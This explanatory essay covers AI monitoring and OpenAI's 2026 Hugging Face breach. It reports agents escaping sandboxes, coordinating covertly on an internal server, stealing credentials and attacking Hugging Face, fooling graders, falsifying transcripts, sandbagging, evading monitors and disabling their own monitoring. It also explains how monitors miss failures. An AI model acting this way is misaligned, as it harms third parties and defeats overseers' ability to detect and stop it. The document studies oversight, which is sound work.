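For evidence closer to real use, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given its coding agent, Codex. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn with simulated tools, then ran its monitor on the results. The monitor raised flags of severity 3 or higher on 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but some of the flags may be false alarms. Outside synthetic tests, every severity-4 flag so far has been false.

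The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the runs and Sol's in 2.8%. Excluding all these runs didn't remove the gap between the models.

| Monitor | Evidence | Result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
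| Anthropic's layered summaries | Staff ratings of real and red-team sessions | 96% accurate enough, 98% complete enough | How much misuse the system misses |
| OpenAI's monitor for long runs | Replays of known failures | Catches considerably more than before | Its recall, and how it handles new failures |
| OpenAI's monitor on Codex tasks | Simulated endings to 54,218 real tasks | Severe flags on 0.063% of Astra's runs and 0.135% of Sol's | How many flags were right, and how many failures it missed |

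Tests on known failures give the best evidence of recall, but OpenAI didn't quantify the results of its replays, and Anthropic's finding that the two-stage check in Claude Code missed 17% of overeager actions comes from a small test. The large test on ordinary tasks measures how often the monitor raises an alarm, not how often something goes wrong.

### Which sessions the monitor reads

A monitor can't catch failures in sessions it doesn't check. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, and it didn't monitor every run in which a model had tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026 it extended monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools.

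OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring also covers all outside use of Astra with tools. The system card describes some differences between products.

| Where Astra runs | Monitored? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Inside OpenAI, with tools | Yes | Staff get an alert and can stop the run |
| Codex, ChatGPT and most connected sessions through the Responses API | Yes | The system can pause or end the conversation |
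| Responses API requests that keep no link to earlier ones | Yes, one at a time | The customer can get an alert, but the system can't pause the conversation |
| Chat Completions API, where Astra can't reason and use tools together | No | None from this monitor |

Outside OpenAI, the monitor runs alongside the agent without approving each step, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor reacts. If OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data, it may also be unable to explain in detail why it paused a conversation.

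### Failures without a category

A monitor built from past incidents is best at finding similar ones. After the refund problem, the shop might tell its monitor to flag refunds promised to bereaved customers. The monitor could then miss a refund promised to someone who has just lost a job.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, makes a similar objection to OpenAI's handling of its long-running model. He argues that a developer who keeps patching the latest issue is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI replies, in effect, that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so developers need limited releases, monitoring and the ability to pause. That is a good argument for watching real use, but the monitoring still has to notice failures unlike the ones that inspired it.

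Broader instructions can help monitors catch harms that nobody listed. Anthropic tells its summarising model to flag plainly harmful use even if the written list of harms doesn't describe it. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which weren't on the list. But this is only one example, and the danger was obvious. A model may be less likely to flag a kind reply that breaks a shop's refund policy.

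| Method | How it could reveal the refund problem | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor with fixed categories | Somebody has already listed improper refunds | Misses whatever the list leaves out |
| Open-ended summaries | A summary mentions a promise that breaks the policy | The summarising model has to realise that the promise matters |
| Clustering | Many similar refund conversations form a group | Rare failures don't form a group |
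| Anomaly detection | Refunds per session rise above their usual level | Unusual activity is often harmless |

*Anomaly detection* means learning what activity normally looks like and flagging departures from it. It can flag failures that nobody named in advance, but the team still has to choose what to measure. If the invented company flagged the most unusual 0.1% of its sessions, its reviewers would get 10,000 alerts a day even when nothing had gone wrong. And if the shop's agent had been too generous since its first day, its generosity would look normal and wouldn't be flagged.

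### When monitors make the same mistakes

A company might hope to catch more failures by adding a second monitor. How much this helps depends on whether the two monitors miss different cases. Suppose each misses a share *m* of failures, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If two monitors each miss 10% of failures and their misses are independent, only 1% of failures get past both. That rises to 5.5% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. If both monitors miss exactly the same failures, the second catches no additional failures.

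A monitor can also share a blind spot with the model it watches, especially if the two learned from similar data. When OpenAI gave Astra coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as a normal way of organising code. GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described the same kind of workaround as bypassing the rules. This is partly why the monitor did worse on Astra's short explanations than on Sol's. OpenAI says the wording isn't necessarily deliberate concealment, and a monitor can be misled by an excuse that the model itself accepts. AISI's researchers suspected something similar at Anthropic, where the monitor would probably have accepted Mythos 5's faulty reasoning.

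Developers can try to make their safeguards' errors less alike. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous biological requests separately from the classifiers that look for them, so that the two safeguards are less likely to fail together. Developers can also give monitors different evidence. A monitor that sees only actions can't be misled by a bad argument in the chain of thought, but it often can't tell whether a model did poorly on purpose or lacked the ability.

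### GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only to the extent that a model's written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's *monitorability*, the extent to which monitors can detect its misbehaviour, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter and sometimes empty, and they often left out the evidence a monitor needed. The gap largely closed in several tests when researchers compared reasoning of the same length, but it remained in others. For example, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but Astra wrote its reasoning as if it had reached the answer independently.

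Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In some tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. In another, the monitors did better only because Astra was worse at hiding a violation. Monitors that saw the full record, as OpenAI's production monitors do, generally did worse with Astra.

AISI tested two abilities that could make monitoring harder. Astra followed instructions about the form of its own reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could also solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the second result. AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

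OpenAI tested whether Astra could avoid detection when told to. Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning. Because Astra was instructed to avoid detection, these tests don't show that it tries to escape monitoring in ordinary work.

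The finding complicates the comparison on the 54,218 Codex tasks, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour there from the chain of thought. Astra had 34 severe flags to Sol's 73, and the gap might partly reflect Astra's reasoning revealing less. If the whole improvement were an illusion, the monitor would have to be catching Astra's severe misbehaviour at only 47% of the rate it catches Sol's. That seems unlikely, given other tests that measured outcomes. In simulated workplaces, the share of runs with outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra.

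OpenAI hasn't found the cause. It is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it during training, and quite confident that Astra's architecture doesn't explain its greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. Several safety experts were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and called for an industry-wide standard.

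*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring very probably won't be able to do the job OpenAI now gives it. OpenAI says that similar declines in future generations of models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It is studying alternatives, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity. It also says it will not accept a decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. But it has not said what the limit is, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it has kept this promise.

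### Does monitoring save human attention?

The main reason to use AI monitors is volume. At ten minutes each, people would need about 9,000 hours to read Astra's 54,218 Codex runs, but less than six to read the 34 severe ones. No realistic amount of hiring would let people read every run, and the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues showed that people aren't necessarily better monitors than AI.

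The opposing argument is that people still don't have time to read everything the monitor flags. The monitor also flagged 13.62% of Astra's runs at severity 1 or 2. Reading those runs, about 7,400 in total, would take about 1,200 hours, and if people skip them, they are trusting the monitor to tell minor problems from serious ones.

Developers can also use models to check the monitors. Anthropic, for instance, is working on automated measures of summary quality. This further reduces how much people have to read, but a checker with the same blind spots as the monitor would confirm its mistakes. There are too many sessions for people to do the first reading, but they still need to read some that no machine selected.

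### How much people need to read

How many sessions would that be? Suppose the invented company's monitor catches *C* = 90 harmful sessions a day and leaves *N* = ten million unflagged. If its recall is *R*, it misses *C*(1 − *R*)/*R* harmful sessions a day. By the rule of three, reviewers who want to show with 95% confidence that the recall is at least *R* need a clean random sample of about

*n* = 3*NR*/(*C*(1 − *R*))

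| Recall to demonstrate | Unflagged sessions to read without finding a miss | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 330,000 | 28,000 |
| 80% | 1.3 million | 110,000 |
| 90% | 3 million | 250,000 |

These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only 70%, the sample size in the first row rises to about 480,000 sessions. If reviewers found no failures in a smaller sample of 15,000 sessions, the monitor could still be missing up to 2,000 failures a day, so its recall could be as low as 4%.

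Sampling more heavily where misses are likely saves most of this work. Suppose eight of the ten harmful sessions missed each day are among the 10,000 that scored just below the alert threshold. Reviewers would then find about ten misses by reading 12,500 sessions from that group over several days, which takes roughly 1,000 hours. With a purely random sample, they would have to read ten million sessions to find as many. To estimate the total number of misses, they weight each one by how heavily they sampled, so if they read one session in eight, each miss they find counts as eight.

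This doesn't work for failures that the monitor scores as harmless, as it probably will with new ones. The company could look for those with a second monitor that uses different evidence. If people confirm 90 harmful sessions from the first monitor and 80 from the second, with 72 on both lists, the estimated total is 90 × 80/72 = 100, so the first monitor missed about ten. Ecologists use the same method to count animals when they can't catch them all. The method assumes that the monitors' misses are independent. If shared blind spots raised the overlap to 78, the estimate would fall to about 92, and the company would think the first monitor had missed only two.

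A reasonable plan would therefore devote most of the reading time to cases that score just below the threshold or that monitors disagree on, and the rest to a random sample of everything else. In the shop, an employee reading that sample might find a polite, friendly conversation that every monitor had passed, in which the agent gave away a refund.

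## Why did the warnings before the Hugging Face breach not stop it?

Even when staff notice a problem in time, they may not stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, after people at OpenAI had seen several warning signs. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials (passwords and access keys) and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. An unreleased research model led the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined in.

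The breach happened during a test that OpenAI ran without its usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that giving the agents the software and standing instructions of Codex, its coding product, could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of their earlier rate. The breach is therefore weak evidence of how often agents in public products would make such attacks.

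OpenAI's handling of the warnings is still relevant to deployed systems because the agents were acting on live infrastructure. As with a public product, staff had to notice a signal, interpret it, tell someone with authority and stop the system. Stopping was easier here than it would be with a product, because pausing an evaluation delays some research but doesn't cut off customers.

### What staff saw in May and June

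OpenAI meant most of the agents to work separately and many to work without internet access. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed. It left a note on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied the agents with software packages, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI doesn't name the team or describe any decision that followed, and the agents kept using the board.

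Also on 26 May, agents found six Hugging Face users' access keys that had leaked online, and used them to create files on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. OpenAI doesn't mention this activity when describing what the team saw, so the team may not have known about it.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged a *port sweep*, in which a program checks machines for open connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

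This was the clearest chance to prevent the breach, because the responders had found the unauthorised communication and the agents' movement through the network. They had apparently not discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the Artifactory server, which stopped working. After an alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that revealed the administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began blocking the routes the agents had used. OpenAI also reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog.

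The repair seemed to work at first. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The rebuild had also cleared the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but agents had a new one by that afternoon.

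The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents knew about the break-in, but OpenAI says that at the time of the restart they didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Agents first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the intrusion continued until 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected an attack by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, but OpenAI's later written account gives 17 July.

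By then, OpenAI had known for 12 days that agents had taken over one of its own servers. Nobody there seems to have connected that with the attack on Hugging Face.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents gained control of one of OpenAI's machines and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the secrets included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

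On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI's network. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two while responding to an attack on its own systems. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident and disclosed it publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

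The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack, on OpenAI's own network, that hadn't contributed to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents hadn't attacked OpenAI's network, the company might have taken much longer to discover what they had done elsewhere.

### How much time was there?

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the message board, 12 May | First observation by staff, about 26 May | 14 |
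| First observation by staff | First intrusion at Hugging Face, 11 July | 46 |
| Alert of 27 June | First intrusion | 14 |
| Restart of evaluations, 7 July | First intrusion | 4 |
| First intrusion | Recognition by OpenAI, 20 July | 9 |
| First observation by staff | Recognition by OpenAI | 55 |

The *detection lag* is the time between when a failure first occurs and when the responsible team recognises it. The lag was nine days for the intrusion at Hugging Face. It was 69 days for the agents' unauthorised communication if the team recognised it on 20 July, though some employees had seen the message board after 14 days.

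The 46 days before the intrusion also gave the agents time to learn. Willison reports that OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent experimental model on 11 June. This was probably the model that led the attack, because OpenAI describes the attacking model in similar terms and says it trained while the message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents increased sharply during one of the model's training runs.

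If someone had closed the message board within 16 days of the first observation, this model might never have learned to use it. The board, which looked like a curiosity in late May, may have made a later model more dangerous.

### Did staff read each signal too narrowly?

Each signal had an ordinary explanation. Attackers check machines for open connections, so an agent might do the same in ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can attack software. The overloaded server had a security flaw that needed a patch. Hugging Face's disclosure looked like trouble at a supplier.

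The staff's response each time fits these narrow readings. They let the evaluation run, repaired the server and asked about OpenAI's own data. This is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published what staff were thinking in May and June.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that his team hadn't known in July about the agents' covert communication. He described the team's "investigative thesis" as "wildly different from what we know now".

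Stuckey's account doesn't describe fixation, which means keeping an explanation despite evidence against it. If his team didn't know the message board existed, they could hardly have weighed it as evidence. The June responders are harder to excuse on those grounds because they had found the board.

The June responders may also have understood the activity and considered it acceptable in a hacking test. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs after the breach, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of them. If staff had grown used to such behaviour, another example would have seemed less alarming, much as some erosion of the shuttle's O-rings came to seem normal. But the June responders may not have known about the trend.

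OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The caveat about hindsight is partly fair. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts that spring turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't calculate how strong a warning the June alert was.

But people could see at the time that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The agents had broken a limit that OpenAI had set, and that was a reason to investigate whatever they did next.

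### Who knew, and who could stop the run?

A second explanation is that what some employees knew didn't reach the people who could act on it. This is the best-documented explanation, because OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about a message board that other employees had seen in May and June.

The gap mattered most when OpenAI decided to resume its evaluations. The repair would have been sensible if one agent had found one flaw. If the leaders had known that agents in separate runs were sharing discoveries, they would have had reason to expect an agent that found another flaw to share it with the others.

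Poor communication is a weaker explanation for the June decision, because the people who advised against stopping were part of the response that had uncovered the activity. Axios and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both report that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. But OpenAI says they "advised" this, which leaves open whether someone more senior made the decision.

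It also explains only part of the July decision. The leaders knew that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server, which was serious even without a message board. They still restarted the evaluations two days after discovering the takeover.

Outsiders had little chance of correcting these judgements. The Next Web points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models only once those models are on the market. The model that led the attack was never on the market, so the requirement did not apply.

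Most of what the public knows about the May and June decisions comes from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

### Runs that no monitor was reading

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused more on employees' use of its most advanced models for coding than on research runs like these. During the attack, agents openly discussed what they were doing. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A monitor reading that sentence would have had strong evidence of a problem without inferring it from network traffic.

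Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, because it didn't alert the researchers running the evaluation. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the events of 8 to 13 July at the time, so the lack of chain-of-thought monitoring is a better explanation for why the company missed them than any misjudgement.

The lack of chain-of-thought monitoring explains the earlier failures less well. In May, June and early July, staff learned about the agents' behaviour by other means and let the runs continue or restarted them. A chain-of-thought monitor might have given them more detail, but they would still have had to decide what to do about the behaviour.

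The June decision looks mainly like a misjudgement. The July restart was partly a failure to pass on information, and gaps in monitoring best explain why the attack then went unseen for a week.

### OpenAI's new rules

In August 2026, OpenAI announced changes that address all three problems. They include the two 30-minute limits already described, one for alerting staff and one for pausing a run unless staff can show that the alert is false. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI is also building software to end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond quickly.

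A new response protocol will list behaviours that staff must escalate, with a required response for each level of severity. These include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security. The protocol will also name the teams that must take part and specify who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart.

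The pause rule reverses the default that seems to have applied in June, when the evaluation continued because nobody had made a strong enough case for stopping it. Staff now have to make the case for continuing, which means more unnecessary pauses. By the delay rule, if one page in 100 is real, pausing is worthwhile as long as the harm it would prevent in the real case is more than 100 times the loss from each pause.

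The rules would probably have helped with each of the main signals, though the effects in this table are inferences.

| Signal | Relevant new rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Message board seen in May | Staff must escalate unauthorised coordination | Security and alignment staff hear about it, if the team follows the rule |
| Alert of 27 June | Pause unless the alert is false | The run pauses, if staff rate the alert as severe |
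| Break-in found on 5 July | Named people approve a restart | Someone is responsible for asking what other teams know |
| Alert of 19 July | Pause within 30 minutes of a page | The run stops before agents read the stored secrets |

The June case shows that the pause rule is ambiguous. The port sweep did happen, but responders could have called the alert false because they considered port sweeps normal in a hacking test. The list of behaviours should help, because responders must escalate unauthorised coordination even if it looks harmless.

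On 19 July, if staff had taken the full hour that the two limits allow, the run would have stopped by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before OpenAI says the secrets were stolen. But an hour can be too long. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from its server.

### Would the current monitor have caught the attack?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have detected the agents' early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The company later tested its expanded system by replaying the recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before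 the breach.

Thirty hours would probably have been enough time to stop the breach. The new rules would have required staff to pause the run within half an hour of being paged, so the agents would not have had the rest of the time they used to reach Hugging Face.

However, the 30-minute figure depends on when the escape began. If "more than 30 hours" means only slightly more, OpenAI's timeline puts the alert between late on 9 July and the morning of 10 July UTC, depending on whether the breach began with the first stolen data or the first command that agents ran. By then, agents had been able to reach the internet for about two days. OpenAI may have counted from a later escape on the night of 9 July, when an agent got past its network controls.

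An alert at that time would have come too late for a customer of the cloud service Modal, because agents had already run code in an application the customer hosted there, at 08:30 UTC on 9 July. The monitor could still have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI's claim doesn't establish that it would have prevented every intrusion.

During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. If the replayed system included those improvements, the test shows that OpenAI can now recognise this attack, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would recognise a different one.

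The test was also easier because the agents wrote openly about deceiving the graders. The monitor might do less well with GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning reveals less.

A fair test would also include thousands of ordinary runs from the same weeks, to measure how many other alerts the monitor would have raised. If staff had received 50 false pages on 9 July, they might have treated the real one as another false alarm. Even the correct alert in June had not led to a pause.

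### How the rules worked in September

On 20 September 2026, a research model in training escaped its restricted environment through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Business Today describes what appears to be the same incident. OpenAI's monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way.

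People noticed the escape in 15 minutes, which was within OpenAI's 30-minute target and far faster than in July, when the company took nine days to recognise the attack on Hugging Face. But the 15 minutes don't measure how quickly they stopped the escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. How quickly staff decide to use a shutdown control matters less if it doesn't work.

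One quick detection can't show how reliable the monitor is, because a monitor that missed half of all escapes would still have had an even chance of catching this one. If it missed others, OpenAI might not know. The escape also resembled the July incident, which had led OpenAI to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

The other incidents OpenAI disclosed in September are less encouraging. On 25 September, it said it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) describes two of them in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one, agents found developer keys for accessing Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In the other, agents took free information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it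 elsewhere on the internet.

Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said separately that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. The incidents took place over the summer, and some may have happened before the company expanded its monitoring, so they don't necessarily show that the new rules failed. But they suggest that agents can misbehave on other organisations' websites without causing anything as obvious as the July outage.

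Hours after this disclosure, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. TechSpot links the pause to the escape of 20 September, while Condon reports it alongside the government incidents. Either way, OpenAI stopped far more work than the single evaluation it had left running in June. But by then it was also under pressure from lawmakers and technical experts, so the pause isn't clear evidence that staff would stop a run over a private warning.

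OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. The 30-minute rule depends on a monitor raising an alert, but in October OpenAI reported several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

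## What do teams learn by going back over the record?

When nobody stops a failure in time, the team can still learn from the records the failure left. An *incident review* reconstructs what happened, who saw what, and why they acted as they did.

### How a review works

Suppose the shop finally discovers the improper refunds. Its review would have five steps.

1. Staff copy the conversations, the chatbot's instructions and the payment records before anyone repairs the chatbot, because a repair can overwrite the evidence.
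2. They build a timeline with two dates for each event: when it happened and when somebody at the shop learned of it. A complaint that arrived on Monday but stayed unopened until Friday couldn't have influenced a decision on Wednesday.
3. They investigate the cause separately from the failure to notice it. The chatbot made the promises because its instructions didn't mention bereavement, but it went on making them for months because nobody compared refund totals. New instructions would fix only the first problem.
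4. They search older records for the same pattern, including customers who mentioned an illness or a lost job.
5. They turn the findings into tests and check that the old version of the chatbot fails them.

Preserving records is harder when the system under review can alter them. OpenAI kept a copy of the Artifactory server's storage when it took the server offline on 5 July 2026. But outside investigators had to study the later message board from a copy made on 20 July. By then, agents had administrator access to the machines running the board, so the investigators couldn't rule out that agents had changed some messages.

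Timelines also need correcting as evidence comes in. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face first misdescribed how long the July attack lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, and agents spent two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems. Someone who searched only the logs from the shorter period would miss the preparations. Dubach recommends dating each correction so that readers can see what the company knew at each point.

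### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public account of the July attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

OpenAI agreed to seven questions about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not assess the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, or the quality of the company's safeguards and response.

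They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs in ExploitGym can't be broken into through the intended weakness.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had described the goal as stealing solutions. Locking away the answers to prevent the attack wouldn't have removed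 the agents' main reason for it.

Some agents also learned to falsify their own records by making a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contain falsified entries of this kind.

All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious attempts. A more skilful one might leave no trace, so 7% is a minimum. Wijk and colleagues think they would have seen some intermediate cases if agents had become that skilful.

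### How more data changed the findings

The investigators originally had two days. OpenAI invited them back twice after they said that their data might be incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | Clearer about the agents' reasoning, unsure how well they coordinated |
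| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | Could trace joint projects and found the falsified commands |

OpenAI had selected the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of particular security flaws. The investigators tested this selection by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%.

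For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board's location. The investigators then traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. With one message in 100 untraced, agents outside the collection could still plausibly have written as many as 5% of the messages. The transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

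The second search worked better because nobody had to know in advance what the attack looked like. The shop could likewise search for every conversation that led to a refund, not just those containing the word "funeral".

The transcripts didn't record the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. They looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock, for example by running a command that displays the date. If an agent saw time *t*₁ and then, *n* steps later, time *t*₂, they estimated the time of step *k* between them as

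*t* = *t*₁ + (*k*/*n*)(*t*₂ − *t*₁)

If an agent saw the time 10:00 and, 30 steps later, 11:00, the investigators estimated that the tenth step happened at 10:20. These estimates are wrong when some steps take much longer than others, but in most checks they were accurate enough to let the investigators follow events across hundreds of agents.

### Using a suspect to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, a person would need more than 120,000 hours to read them all. The investigators therefore read selected passages themselves and had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI.

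Sol made serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of one chart, and nobody noticed for some time. In another analysis, it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its first search for deception missed the falsified commands, which the investigators found only through follow-up work.

Sol tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. A second copy of Sol suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the action. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

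About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. The investigators never caught it lying about the evidence, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A second model from another developer might have exposed some errors, since it would probably have missed different things. But without AI, they couldn't have completed an investigation of this size in six days.

### Who controlled the investigation?

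OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the investigators to 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. The investigators also couldn't experiment with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers couldn't use it.

Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their editing decisions.

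Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened. He thinks the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure is probably a better indication of how severe the incident was. The chosen dates also excluded the emails in which two employees had warned executives months earlier (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that nuclear and aviation companies give inspectors access even though they also have trade secrets.

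These criticisms limit what the investigation can establish about OpenAI's conduct. They affect its account of the agents less, because OpenAI eventually supplied nearly all the relevant transcripts and the investigators checked how complete they were. The investigation's terms were also less restrictive than those of an earlier review by METR (2025), which needed OpenAI's approval before publication.

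In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can still choose which employees Apollo interviews and withhold information from it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

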